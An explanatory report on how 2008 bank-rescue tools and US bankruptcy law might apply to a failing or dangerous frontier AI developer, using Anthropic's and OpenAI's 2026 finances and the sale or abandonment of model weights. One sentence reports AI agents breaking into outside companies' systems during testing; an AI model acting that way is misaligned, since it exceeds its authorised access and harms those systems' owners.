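# Applying the 2008 rescue tools to a failing or dangerous frontier AI developer

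## What tools did governments use on failing firms in 2008?

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 ruined or nearly ruined many banks, mortgage companies, insurers and securities firms after US house prices fell. Governments took control of some of these firms, sold others to stronger rivals, bought shares in many, and split off the loss-making parts of a few to close them. Most of the cases are American, though Britain had already nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock in February 2008. Some of the powers came from statutes that Congress had just passed, and others from decades-old statutes that officials interpreted broadly.

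Governments may one day face similar choices with a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Such a company might run out of money, or its conduct might threaten public safety even while it had enough money. How much the 2008 tools would help depends on what they did then and on the legal powers behind them.

### How a sound bank can fail in a week

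A company is illiquid when it cannot pay its bills as they fall due, and insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. Take an invented bank, with figures in millions of dollars:

| What the bank has | | Who has a claim on it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Depositors and overnight lenders | 92 |
| Home loans, due over 20 years | 90 | Shareholders | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

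The home loans are good, and the bank is solvent because it would have 8 million left for its shareholders after paying every debt. But the depositors and lenders can ask for their money on any morning, and the bank has only 10 million in cash. If they ask for 30 million on Monday, the bank must find another 20 million by the evening. It can sell home loans, but a buyer with one afternoon to look at them offers 85 cents on the dollar. To raise 20 million, the bank must sell loans worth 23.5 million, and it loses nearly half of the shareholders' stake. If they ask for 60 million, the bank must sell loans worth 58.8 million. It then loses 8.8 million, which is more than the shareholders' stake, and becomes insolvent.

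Lenders who ask for their money early get all of it, while those who wait may not. Every lender can work this out in advance, so even one who thinks the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw if others seem likely to. By contrast, a manufacturer whose debts fell due in ten years would have that long to find the money.

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest US securities firm, took no ordinary deposits but had the same weakness, because it paid for much of its business with overnight loans that it had to renew each day. Seth Carpenter, an official at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), said in an interview that such funding was like a home mortgage that the owner must refinance every week. The interview appears in *March 2008*, a chapter of the final report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. On Monday 10 March 2008 the rating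 agency Moody's downgraded some mortgage securities that Bear had issued. News services shortened the headline until it seemed that Moody's had downgraded Bear itself, and customers and lenders began to pull out. By Thursday the firm was reporting that its liquid assets had fallen by $15 billion, or 88%, according to the New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline*. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Bear, had looked at its cash reserves shortly before and found no significant problem.

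A loan against good assets rescues a firm that is illiquid but solvent, and the lender gets its money back. If the firm is insolvent, a loan only delays the loss to shareholders, creditors or taxpayers. Officials in 2008 often had a weekend to decide whether a firm was illiquid or insolvent, and the evidence could point both ways. In September 2008 the insurer AIG had more than $1 trillion in assets but not enough cash to last the following week, because its regulated insurance subsidiaries held most of the group's liquid assets. That looks like illiquidity, but the economists McDonald and Paulson later checked AIG's claim that its property-backed securities were certain to pay in full and found real write-downs. They concluded that AIG had both liquidity and solvency problems.

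### The terms

An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court. A judge holds off the creditors while the company either reorganises and keeps operating or sells its assets. The money then goes out in a fixed order, broadly to lenders with a claim on particular property first, then to other creditors, and last to shareholders, who often get nothing.

Failing US banks go into receivership instead, which means that a public agency takes over the bank to sell or close it. The receiver is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Conservatorship also puts a public official in charge, but the aim is to keep the company running and restore it to health. According to *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008), which the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) published on the day it announced its two conservatorships, the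 conservator takes over all the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders.

A government can also invest in a failing firm. Preferred shares pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and they usually carry no vote on everyday business. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so its holder gains if the rescue works. Control rights are powers to appoint directors, veto decisions or direct operations. They are separate from any claim on profits, so an investor may have a large stake and little control, or the reverse. In 1980 the FDIC used several of these devices on First Pennsylvania, a failing Philadelphia bank. It lent the bank $325 million without interest for five years, took warrants over a majority of the stock and replaced most of the senior executives and directors. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues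 of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), a preliminary staff paper that the commissioners had not approved, describes the case.

### March to December 2008

The Fed sent emergency money to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase, a much larger bank, on 14 March, and on 16 March JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm with further help from the Fed. Over the summer, losses on risky mortgages put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in danger of defaulting on $5.4 trillion of obligations. Congress had chartered these two shareholder-owned companies to buy home loans from lenders. Their boards consented to conservatorship on 6 September, and the government announced it the next day.

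Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest securities firm, was next. Officials spent the weekend of 12–14 September looking for a buyer and found none, and on 15 September Lehman filed the largest bankruptcy in US history. A money market fund, a kind of savings fund that investors expect to return every dollar, held almost $800 million of Lehman's short-term debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled money out of other money market funds until the Treasury guaranteed the funds on 19 September. On 16 September, the Fed had offered AIG an $85 billion loan in return for a 79.9% government stake.

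The FDIC took over Washington Mutual, one of the ten largest US deposit-taking institutions, on 25 September and sold most of it to JPMorgan. A few days later the House of Representatives voted down the Treasury's plan for a general rescue fund. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, and President Bush signed it that day. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, with $700 billion to spend. By 14 October nine large banks had agreed to sell preferred shares to the Treasury, and in November Citigroup needed a second investment. From December the Treasury also lent TARP money to the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler, both of which went through bankruptcy in 2009.

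### Four tools and the law behind them

Conservatorship had the clearest legal footing. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* explains that the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has run the two companies with the combined powers of their managers, boards and shareholders, while they have continued to do business as corporations. Congress created the agency and gave it this power in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which became law on 30 July 2008, 38 days before the agency used the power. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* describes the procedure as generally similar to the way bank regulators already dealt with insolvent banks.

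In a brokered merger, officials found a stronger firm to take over the weak one and, where they had to, made the purchase bearable by taking on assets that the buyer feared. Commission staff found that regulators usually paid to keep a failing firm going by itself only when no merger partner was available. For banks the power was on the books. The FDIC sold Washington Mutual as its receiver. To help a buyer of Wachovia, another large bank, the Treasury invoked an exception for systemic risk that Congress had written into banking law in 1991 and that nobody had used before. (Wells Fargo then bought Wachovia without the help.)

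Bear Stearns was a securities firm that the Fed did not supervise. To lend in its rescue, officials relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed the Fed to lend to individuals, partnerships and corporations in "unusual and exigent circumstances". *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* (Fettig 2008) traces the provision to 1932. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* calls it obscure and notes that the Fed had not used it to lend to nonbank financial firms since the 1930s. The Bear loan was less improvised than that suggests, because Congress had widened the section in 1991 at the request of Wall Street firms, with emergencies like this one in mind, and the text covered loans to securities firms. The way the New York Fed made the loan was bolder. It set up a new company, Maiden Lane LLC, and lent it about $29 billion to buy assets from Bear so that JPMorgan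 would not have to keep them.

Buying shares gave the government a claim on the firm's recovery and, in some cases, a say in how it was run. Officials stretched their legal powers furthest with AIG, because Section 13(3) covers lending and does not mention acquiring most of the borrower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Fed and the Treasury eventually authorised $182.3 billion of aid for AIG. It also recorded the controversy that followed. After 3 October, express authority from Congress let the Treasury buy into banks without relying on the Fed's powers. It bought about $261 billion of bank shares under TARP, but most of these purchases brought dividends and very little control. Citigroup was an exception, at least in the size of the stake. In 2009 the Treasury exchanged its preferred shares there for a package that left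 it with 34% of the company.

In separation and wind-down, officials moved the damaged or dangerous parts of a firm elsewhere and disposed of them slowly so that the rest could carry on. Maiden Lane did this for Bear's mortgage assets, and two sister companies did it for AIG's. These companies did not have to sell in a panic, so they avoided the 85-cent price that sank the invented bank above. The Federal Reserve's *Support for specific institutions* reports that all three had repaid their Fed loans in full, with interest, by June 2012. Citigroup kept its troubled assets, and the government agreed to bear part of any unusually large losses on a pool of about $306 billion. Bankruptcy courts approved the sale of the carmakers' businesses worth keeping to new companies, and the old companies were left to be closed.

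The legal basis for separation was mixed. The Maiden Lane companies had to rely on Section 13(3). The carmakers got their money from TARP, which Congress had written with financial institutions in mind. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress had created to oversee the fund, asked the Treasury for a legal analysis justifying its use for the carmakers. But the panel called claims of illegality in the bankruptcies themselves "overblown and inaccurate". It therefore questioned the source of the money but not the use of an ordinary court to divide a company in two.

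In Lehman's case, it is hard to tell what the law forbade from what officials preferred not to do. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress on 23 and 24 September that investors had known of Lehman's troubles for some time and had been able to prepare, which is a policy reason. On 7 October he said that Lehman did not have enough good collateral to give the Fed confidence of repayment, which is much closer to a legal limit. He later told the journalist David Wessel that the government would have saved Lehman if TARP had existed. The three statements can all be true, but anyone who argues that Lehman failed because the government lacked the power to save it has to explain why Bernanke did not lead with the collateral argument in September.

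Congress has since restricted the kind of lending that officials used for Bear and AIG. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed may lend under section 13(3) only through programmes with broad eligibility and with the Treasury secretary's prior approval, as Weinberg notes in *Support for Specific Institutions*. The Fed can no longer use that section to make a loan designed for one failing company, whatever its business.

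Before using any of these tools on an AI developer, a government would therefore need to ask whether it would help and whether it would be lawful. Commission staff identified two fears behind the Bear rescue, that its unpaid debts would bring down the firms it owed and that its collapse would make lenders doubt every firm with similar holdings. Protecting creditors from losses directly addressed both. It is much less obvious that this would help when a failing company's customers depend on its service, or when its models could do harm in the wrong hands. The legal limits also matter. The FDIC's powers cover banks, and the conservatorship statute covers Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the other housing-finance bodies that the Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates. Even the loosely worded rescue fund of October 2008 ran into legal trouble when the Treasury spent it on carmakers.

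## How could a frontier AI developer fail, and who would be hurt?

A frontier AI developer could get into trouble in four ways. It could be illiquid, with too little cash to pay this month's computing bill even though investors still valued the business highly. It could be insolvent, for example because it had agreed to rent computers for ten years and its customers no longer paid enough to cover the rent. A court could order it to pay more in damages than it owned. Or it could have plenty of money and act dangerously, for example by releasing a model that helps people build weapons. An emergency loan like those the Fed made in 2008 would deal with the cash shortage but would not make a dangerous company safer.

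### Running out of cash

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published far more about its finances than its main rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires from companies that want to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

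Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its November listing and a private sale of shares to suppliers raised about $107 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Its sales also nearly cover its running costs. Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and in the third quarter the company lost about 3 cents on each dollar of sales, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. The net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

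Anthropic could still run out of cash because of what it has promised to pay for computers. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

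Other figures in the press count different things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, says this sum covers agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. The sum excludes $125–150 billion for capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028–2031. The widely repeated figure of $807 billion is MarketWatch's own total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion is the most complete of these, though it covers 19 years.

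OpenAI looks weaker. It ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). An earlier report in Mint describes a similar sum as projected spending, which a company can cut more easily than a commitment. OpenAI's annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current rate of subscriptions and usage, was $50 billion in November, about the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) reported in the spring that OpenAI had also missed a revenue target early in the year, and that its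 finance chief, Sarah Friar, had raised concerns internally about paying for future computing contracts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money on hand | About $230 billion after the November listing | More than $130 billion at the end of September |
| Yearly sales at the latest rate | About $68 billion (third quarter times four) | About $50 billion (the company's own measure) |
| Profit or loss | Operating loss of about 3% of sales in the third quarter | Expected in the spring to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 |
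| Computing bills to 2030 | About $450 billion | About $750 billion |

Both companies need their sales to grow. If Anthropic's sales stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, and its costs other than computing stayed at their present 45% of sales, it would have about $160 billion left from those 17 quarters before paying for computing. Together with its $230 billion of cash, that makes $390 billion, against computing bills of about $450 billion. This is a rough estimate, and Anthropic could narrow the gap by borrowing or cancelling some contracts. Its deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to leave with 90 days' notice. OpenAI has less cash, lower sales and larger bills over the same years, so it has less time to find new money if its sales stay flat.

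### Owing more than the company is worth

It would be hard to tell whether an AI developer was insolvent. A promise to rent computers differs from an ordinary debt because the supplier must provide something in return, so the developer's loss depends on what that capacity is worth. If Anthropic could re-rent all its contracted capacity at the price it had agreed to pay, its $900.9 billion of commitments would cost it nothing. If market rents fell by a quarter, it would lose about $225 billion, nearly all of its cash. The loss would also depend on the kind of chip. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA expects Google's specialised chips to be harder to re-rent than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

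The value of the models is even less certain. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The shares later fell below their listing price, then rose to 45% above it by early December. An official judging whether the company was solvent could reach opposite conclusions on different days. A model can also lose much of its value when a rival releases a better one, whereas a home loan pays the same interest whatever other banks do.

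### Damages too large to pay

A company cannot pay out more than it has, however much harm it has done. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It leaves victims without full compensation and weakens the company's reason to be careful.

Suppose a hypothetical developer could pay at most $200 billion, and releasing one of its models carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cause $2 trillion of harm. The average cost to society would be $2 billion, so precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. But the developer could lose at most $200 billion, which makes its own average loss at most $200 million. If it considered only its own money, it would spend no more than $200 million on the precautions. A high share price would not help much, because the accident would also destroy most of the company's market value.

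Insurance often reduces this problem, since an insurer can pay victims more than the company could and can demand precautions in return. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million in 2025. If damages bankrupted a developer, the victims would probably have to share what was left with suppliers claiming years of unpaid rent.

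### Danger without a shortage of money

In 2008 officials could set terms because firms such as AIG needed the money. A developer with $230 billion could turn down a government loan and any conditions attached to it. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing while their developers had ample cash.

Action against a dangerous developer could leave it short of cash. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from selling a model, customers would stop paying for it at once, because usage charges make up 79% of the company's revenue. Anthropic would still owe about $6 billion a month for computers. A government planning more than a brief halt to a developer's sales would therefore need to decide who would pay those bills.

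### Customers

The businesses that build AI into their own work would notice a failure first. Two developers receive most of what US enterprises spend on language models through software connections, with Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 31%. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, which based them partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's share may be overstated. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A hospital or government agency that relied on one model would have to test a replacement before it could trust the results.

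Customers might not lose the service, because running existing models is the profitable part of the business. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that it kept about 66 cents of each dollar even after partner fees and marketing. Most of its computing spending goes to training and research. An administrator who stopped that work and got out of the long leases could probably keep Claude running on what customers pay, at least until rivals' newer models drew them away.

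### Suppliers and their lenders

The companies that rent out computers have the most contracted income to lose. Anthropic must pay Google at least $111.1 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The suppliers have to build or buy that capacity in advance, and the contracts protect them if Anthropic wants less than it ordered, but not if it cannot pay.

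Several suppliers have also invested in their customers. Commentators call this circular financing, because part of what a chip maker or cloud company invests in a developer comes back as payment for chips or computing. Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the buyers in the private share sale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* reported that Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, to help it buy Nvidia's chips.

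The chip designer Broadcom has gone further than most by guaranteeing part of the debt used to buy its equipment. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall below 72.5% of the amount still owed. If $60 billion were owed and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion to reach the guaranteed $43.5 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion.

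Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover its lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, so the loan becomes more expensive when Anthropic is less able to pay. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a customer, have to pay out on its guarantee and hold loans worth little, in the same month. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School noted that guarantees like these can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

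CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that now rents out computing capacity, already has little margin for error. Protos (2026) reported that at the end of September it had $41.6 billion of debt for which lenders could pursue the whole company and another $5.2 billion for which they could claim only particular assets, a total of $46.8 billion. Its net interest cost in the third quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. By mid-October some of its bonds had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, and investors wanted a yield of about 15% to hold its debt.

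The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose to 1,130 basis points, or $11.30 a year for each $100 of debt. Protos put the implied chance of default near 60%. That estimate depends on how much lenders would recover, and 60% fits a recovery of about 40 cents on the dollar. It is probably too high, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of bankruptcy by 2029, and OpenAI and Anthropic a 9% chance each by 2027.

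CoreWeave's bonds fell even though no large developer had defaulted. If one did, companies like CoreWeave would lose rent while still owing interest, and their lenders might have to sell chips at the same time as everyone else. Chip prices would then fall, as the prices of the invented bank's home loans did.

### Models without guards

A failing developer might also stop protecting its models. Anthropic relies on automated filters and monitoring to catch people who use its models for weapons or cyberattacks, and it told investors that these safeguards can fail even in normal times. It limits its Mythos model to vetted organisations, and the vetting takes staff. It also listed theft by foreign states or its own employees among its risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Theft would be easier at a company that is cutting costs and has worried staff. The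 main dangers in 2008 were financial losses, which governments could cover by spending enough, but no amount of spending can recall a dangerous model once copies are in circulation.

### Why it would not fail like a bank

Unlike a bank, an AI developer has no depositors who can demand their money back overnight. Its largest bills are due on dates it knows years ahead, so officials would probably have months of warning instead of a weekend. But its income can disappear faster than its bills. In 2025, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts.

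Employees could leave even faster. A bank's home loans keep earning interest after its bankers resign, but an AI developer needs skilled staff to secure its models, fix faults and train new models. Many of them own shares in the company, so a falling share price would give them less reason to stay. Automation may reduce the need for staff. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, although people still had to decide what to build and check that it was safe.

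The model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, are also unlike anything on a bank's balance sheet. A bank gives up a loan when it sells it, but anyone with access to model weights can copy them and leave the original in place. A receiver who secured the company's offices and computers therefore could not be sure of having the only copy. Copying also has an advantage, because a government could keep a safe copy while it looked for a buyer, and the product would survive the company's collapse.

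### Is any developer too big to fail?

Competition is one reason to doubt that any developer is too big to fail. Google and Meta also train powerful models, and businesses can run openly available ones on their own computers. Anthropic itself warned investors that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Much of Anthropic's own coding business came from customers who switched from OpenAI. If a developer failed, much of the loss would also fall on shareholders, including Google and Amazon, which are rich enough to absorb it. Lenders to Bear Stearns and Lehman, by contrast, had expected their money back within days.

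The harm to customers would depend on how quickly rivals could take over. Anthropic has said that demand for its models exceeds its computing power, and if rivals are equally short, they could not take on millions of new users overnight. The owners of the computers the failed company used would have to rent them to someone else, and a rival would need time to make its models run well on unfamiliar chips. These delays are a reason to keep the service going for a few months while customers move, and a government could pay for that without saving the shareholders.

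Competition offers much less protection if the developers get into trouble together. OpenAI's missed target in the autumn contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. A general loss of confidence in AI spending would make it harder for every developer to raise money. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious safety incident at any developer could set off a public backlash against the whole industry. Officials could then find, as they did with Lehman, that no healthy rival was able or willing to take over the failed company's customers.

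## What happens to model weights in an ordinary bankruptcy?

If no government stepped in, a developer that ran out of money would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it settles with its creditors. A judge would oversee the sale of its model weights, which would be its most valuable asset. No frontier developer has gone through this. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), there have been virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, and the recent failure of Builder.ai mostly involved alleged fraud. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about other subjects, including waste oil, genetic data and ice cream.

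### From the filing to the sale

A company does not have to be insolvent to file for bankruptcy, though judges dismiss cases from companies with no real financial trouble. Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy if it has stopped paying its debts. A safety regulator that is not a creditor cannot, so it has no way to use ordinary bankruptcy against a careless developer that is financially healthy.

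The company may file where it is incorporated, where it has its main office or assets, or where an affiliate's case is already open, according to *The Life Cycle of a Chapter 11 Debtor Through the Debtors Eyes*, from the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional body. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, so it could file in either place. The choice matters because federal appeals courts disagree on several points that affect what would happen to the models.

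Once the company files, the automatic stay stops creditors from suing over old debts or seizing property. Cloud companies hold copies of a developer's weights because the developer trains and runs its models on their machines, but an unpaid cloud company could not keep the weights in place of payment. It would generally have to keep supplying computers under its contract, and the developer would have to pay for what it used after the filing. The developer could also cancel long contracts it no longer needed, leaving its suppliers with claims for lost rent that would rank with those of other ordinary creditors.

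Managers usually stay in charge of a company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* explains that the company normally remains "in possession" of its business, with most of the powers and duties of a trustee, an outside person whom the court can put in charge. Judges order a trustee in only a small number of cases, on grounds that include fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement, or the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate (everything the bankrupt company owns). Danger to the public is not a listed ground, though a lawyer could argue that guarding a dangerous model badly was gross mismanagement.

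Managers need no permission for ordinary business, but they must ask the judge before doing anything unusual. DailyDAC, a publication about distressed companies, gives the example of a retailer, which can sell its stock without approval but needs approval to sell whole shops. By the same reasoning, a developer could keep selling access to its models but would need approval to sell the weights. A developer that regularly published its models for anyone to download could argue that publishing another was ordinary business too.

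The company would also need cash quickly. A judge can let a new lender collect before existing ones, which makes it possible to borrow even after filing for bankruptcy. These new lenders often insist on a deadline for selling the business, so they may decide how soon the weights go to auction. Paying Anthropic's computing bills in full for three months would take about $18 billion, so a bankrupt developer would more likely cut back and borrow only enough to keep its service running. Security spending would compete with the company's other expenses for that money.

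Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code governs the sale. The company advertises the assets, bidders compete, and the judge holds a hearing and approves a buyer, who usually takes the assets free of old claims. The process often takes a few months but can go much faster. In September 2008 a judge approved the sale of Lehman's US brokerage business to Barclays five days after Lehman filed.

Bidders in an auction would want to inspect what they are buying, and a losing bidder who had received a copy of the weights could keep it. The seller could avoid this by letting bidders test the model remotely.

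### What the estate would own

Weights are most likely to count as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that the owner must show reasonable efforts to protect the secret, which could be hard for a distressed company that has cut its security staff. A leak could destroy much of the weights' value, so creditors have a financial reason to want the weights guarded, but only until they are paid.

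Copyright is a weaker basis. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that nobody can register a copyright in a work that a machine made without a human author. The case concerned a picture, but a training program also sets a model's weights automatically. A court might still find enough human authorship in the engineers' choices.

A developer can also pledge its weights to a lender as collateral. Baker Donelson advises lenders to check that their paperwork covers weights, because standard descriptions of collateral may not. A lender with a valid claim can usually bid with the debt instead of cash. If a developer owed such a lender $15 billion, the lender could offer that amount for the model without raising any new money, and might then own a model it had no staff to guard.

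A model may depend on training data, software or patents that its developer licenses from other companies, and the owners can often refuse to let the developer pass a licence to a buyer. Courts disagree on whether a bankrupt company can keep such a licence without the owner's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, the appeals courts that cover Delaware and California do not allow this if the law would let the owner refuse a transfer. The appeals court that covers Texas forbids it only if the company actually plans to transfer the licence. Anthropic could therefore lose licences by filing in Delaware or California, its home states, and might have a better chance of keeping them if it first put a Texas affiliate into bankruptcy.

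Other companies may hold licences to the developer's models. Section 365(n) lets them keep using licensed intellectual property, including trade secrets, after the bankrupt owner cancels the agreement, as long as they keep paying royalties. ABI notes that the owner generally cannot sell the property free of the licence if the licensee objects. An October 2025 agreement, for example, gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a buyer who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model might be unable to make Microsoft stop using it. Most customers lack this protection because they buy access to a service and never receive a copy of the model. If the service stopped, they could claim damages but could not demand the weights.

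### Regulators after the filing

The automatic stay has an exception for government agencies that enforce safety law. Under section 362(b)(4), an agency may start or continue a case to enforce its "police and regulatory power" and enforce any judgment except one for money (Buchanan, *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code*). An agency with the right legal powers could therefore make a bankrupt developer switch off a model. If the agency also won a $1 billion penalty judgment, it would have to wait for payment with the other creditors.

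Courts decide whether the exception to the stay applies by looking at the purpose of the agency's action. Under the usual test, an agency may pursue public policy but not its own financial interest (Gatti, 2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* describes an Alabama case in which the state suspended a driver's licence because the driver had not filed an accident report. The judge held that the stay applied, because the report served only to show whether the driver could pay for the damage. The exception does not cover private campaigners, and judges have refused it to an environmental group that sued under the Clean Water Act.

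Fines for past conduct are harder to classify. ABI reports that in November 2024 a Pennsylvania bankruptcy judge applied the stay to a fine against Black Diamond Energy, an oil and gas company that had broken reporting and payment rules. In *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (2026), Kotler and Heaton discuss a 2025 district court decision in that case and conclude that the stay does not protect a bankrupt company from enforcement aimed at safety.

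A bankrupt company that stays in business must also obey state law, because section 959(b) of the federal judicial code requires whoever runs it to manage its property as state law would require of any owner. ABI's *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II* describes the case of Wilner Wood, a bankrupt company that could not afford to meet Maine's conditions for an air-pollution licence. The bankruptcy judge suspended the state's refusal of the licence, but a district judge overturned that order because the law makes no exception for companies that find it a burden. The duty may end once a company is only selling off what is left, since a judge held in a 1984 case that the Justice Department cites that section 959(b) covers property managed for a continuing business and not a liquidation.

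These rules are only as useful as the underlying safety laws, and few laws cover weights. One exception is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A bankrupt developer would still have to follow its framework. But the developer writes the framework itself and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

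### Could a trustee walk away from a dangerous model?

A trustee may abandon property that is a burden or has little value, so that the estate no longer has to pay for it. The main limit on this power comes from *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1986. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil processor, had taken in about 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of highly toxic chemicals, at sites in New York and New Jersey. After it went bankrupt, its trustee abandoned both sites. According to the opinion as published by Justia, he also dismissed the round-the-clock guards in New York and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million on the cleanup.

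The majority held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". It added in a footnote that the limit was narrow and did not cover speculative future violations. Lower courts have since divided. Some let trustees abandon contaminated land when there is no immediate danger, and others require full compliance with environmental law first. JD Supra's *A Bankruptcy Trustee's Power to Abandon* notes that creditors bear the clean-up costs under the stricter rule, while enforcement agencies and perhaps the public bear them under the looser one.

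A developer would sell a valuable model, so abandonment would matter mainly for older models that no longer attract buyers but could still help someone build a weapon. Storing such a model would cost almost nothing, but guarding it would cost far more. A model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A trustee who stopped paying the security team would be doing what Quanta's trustee did when he sent the guards home.

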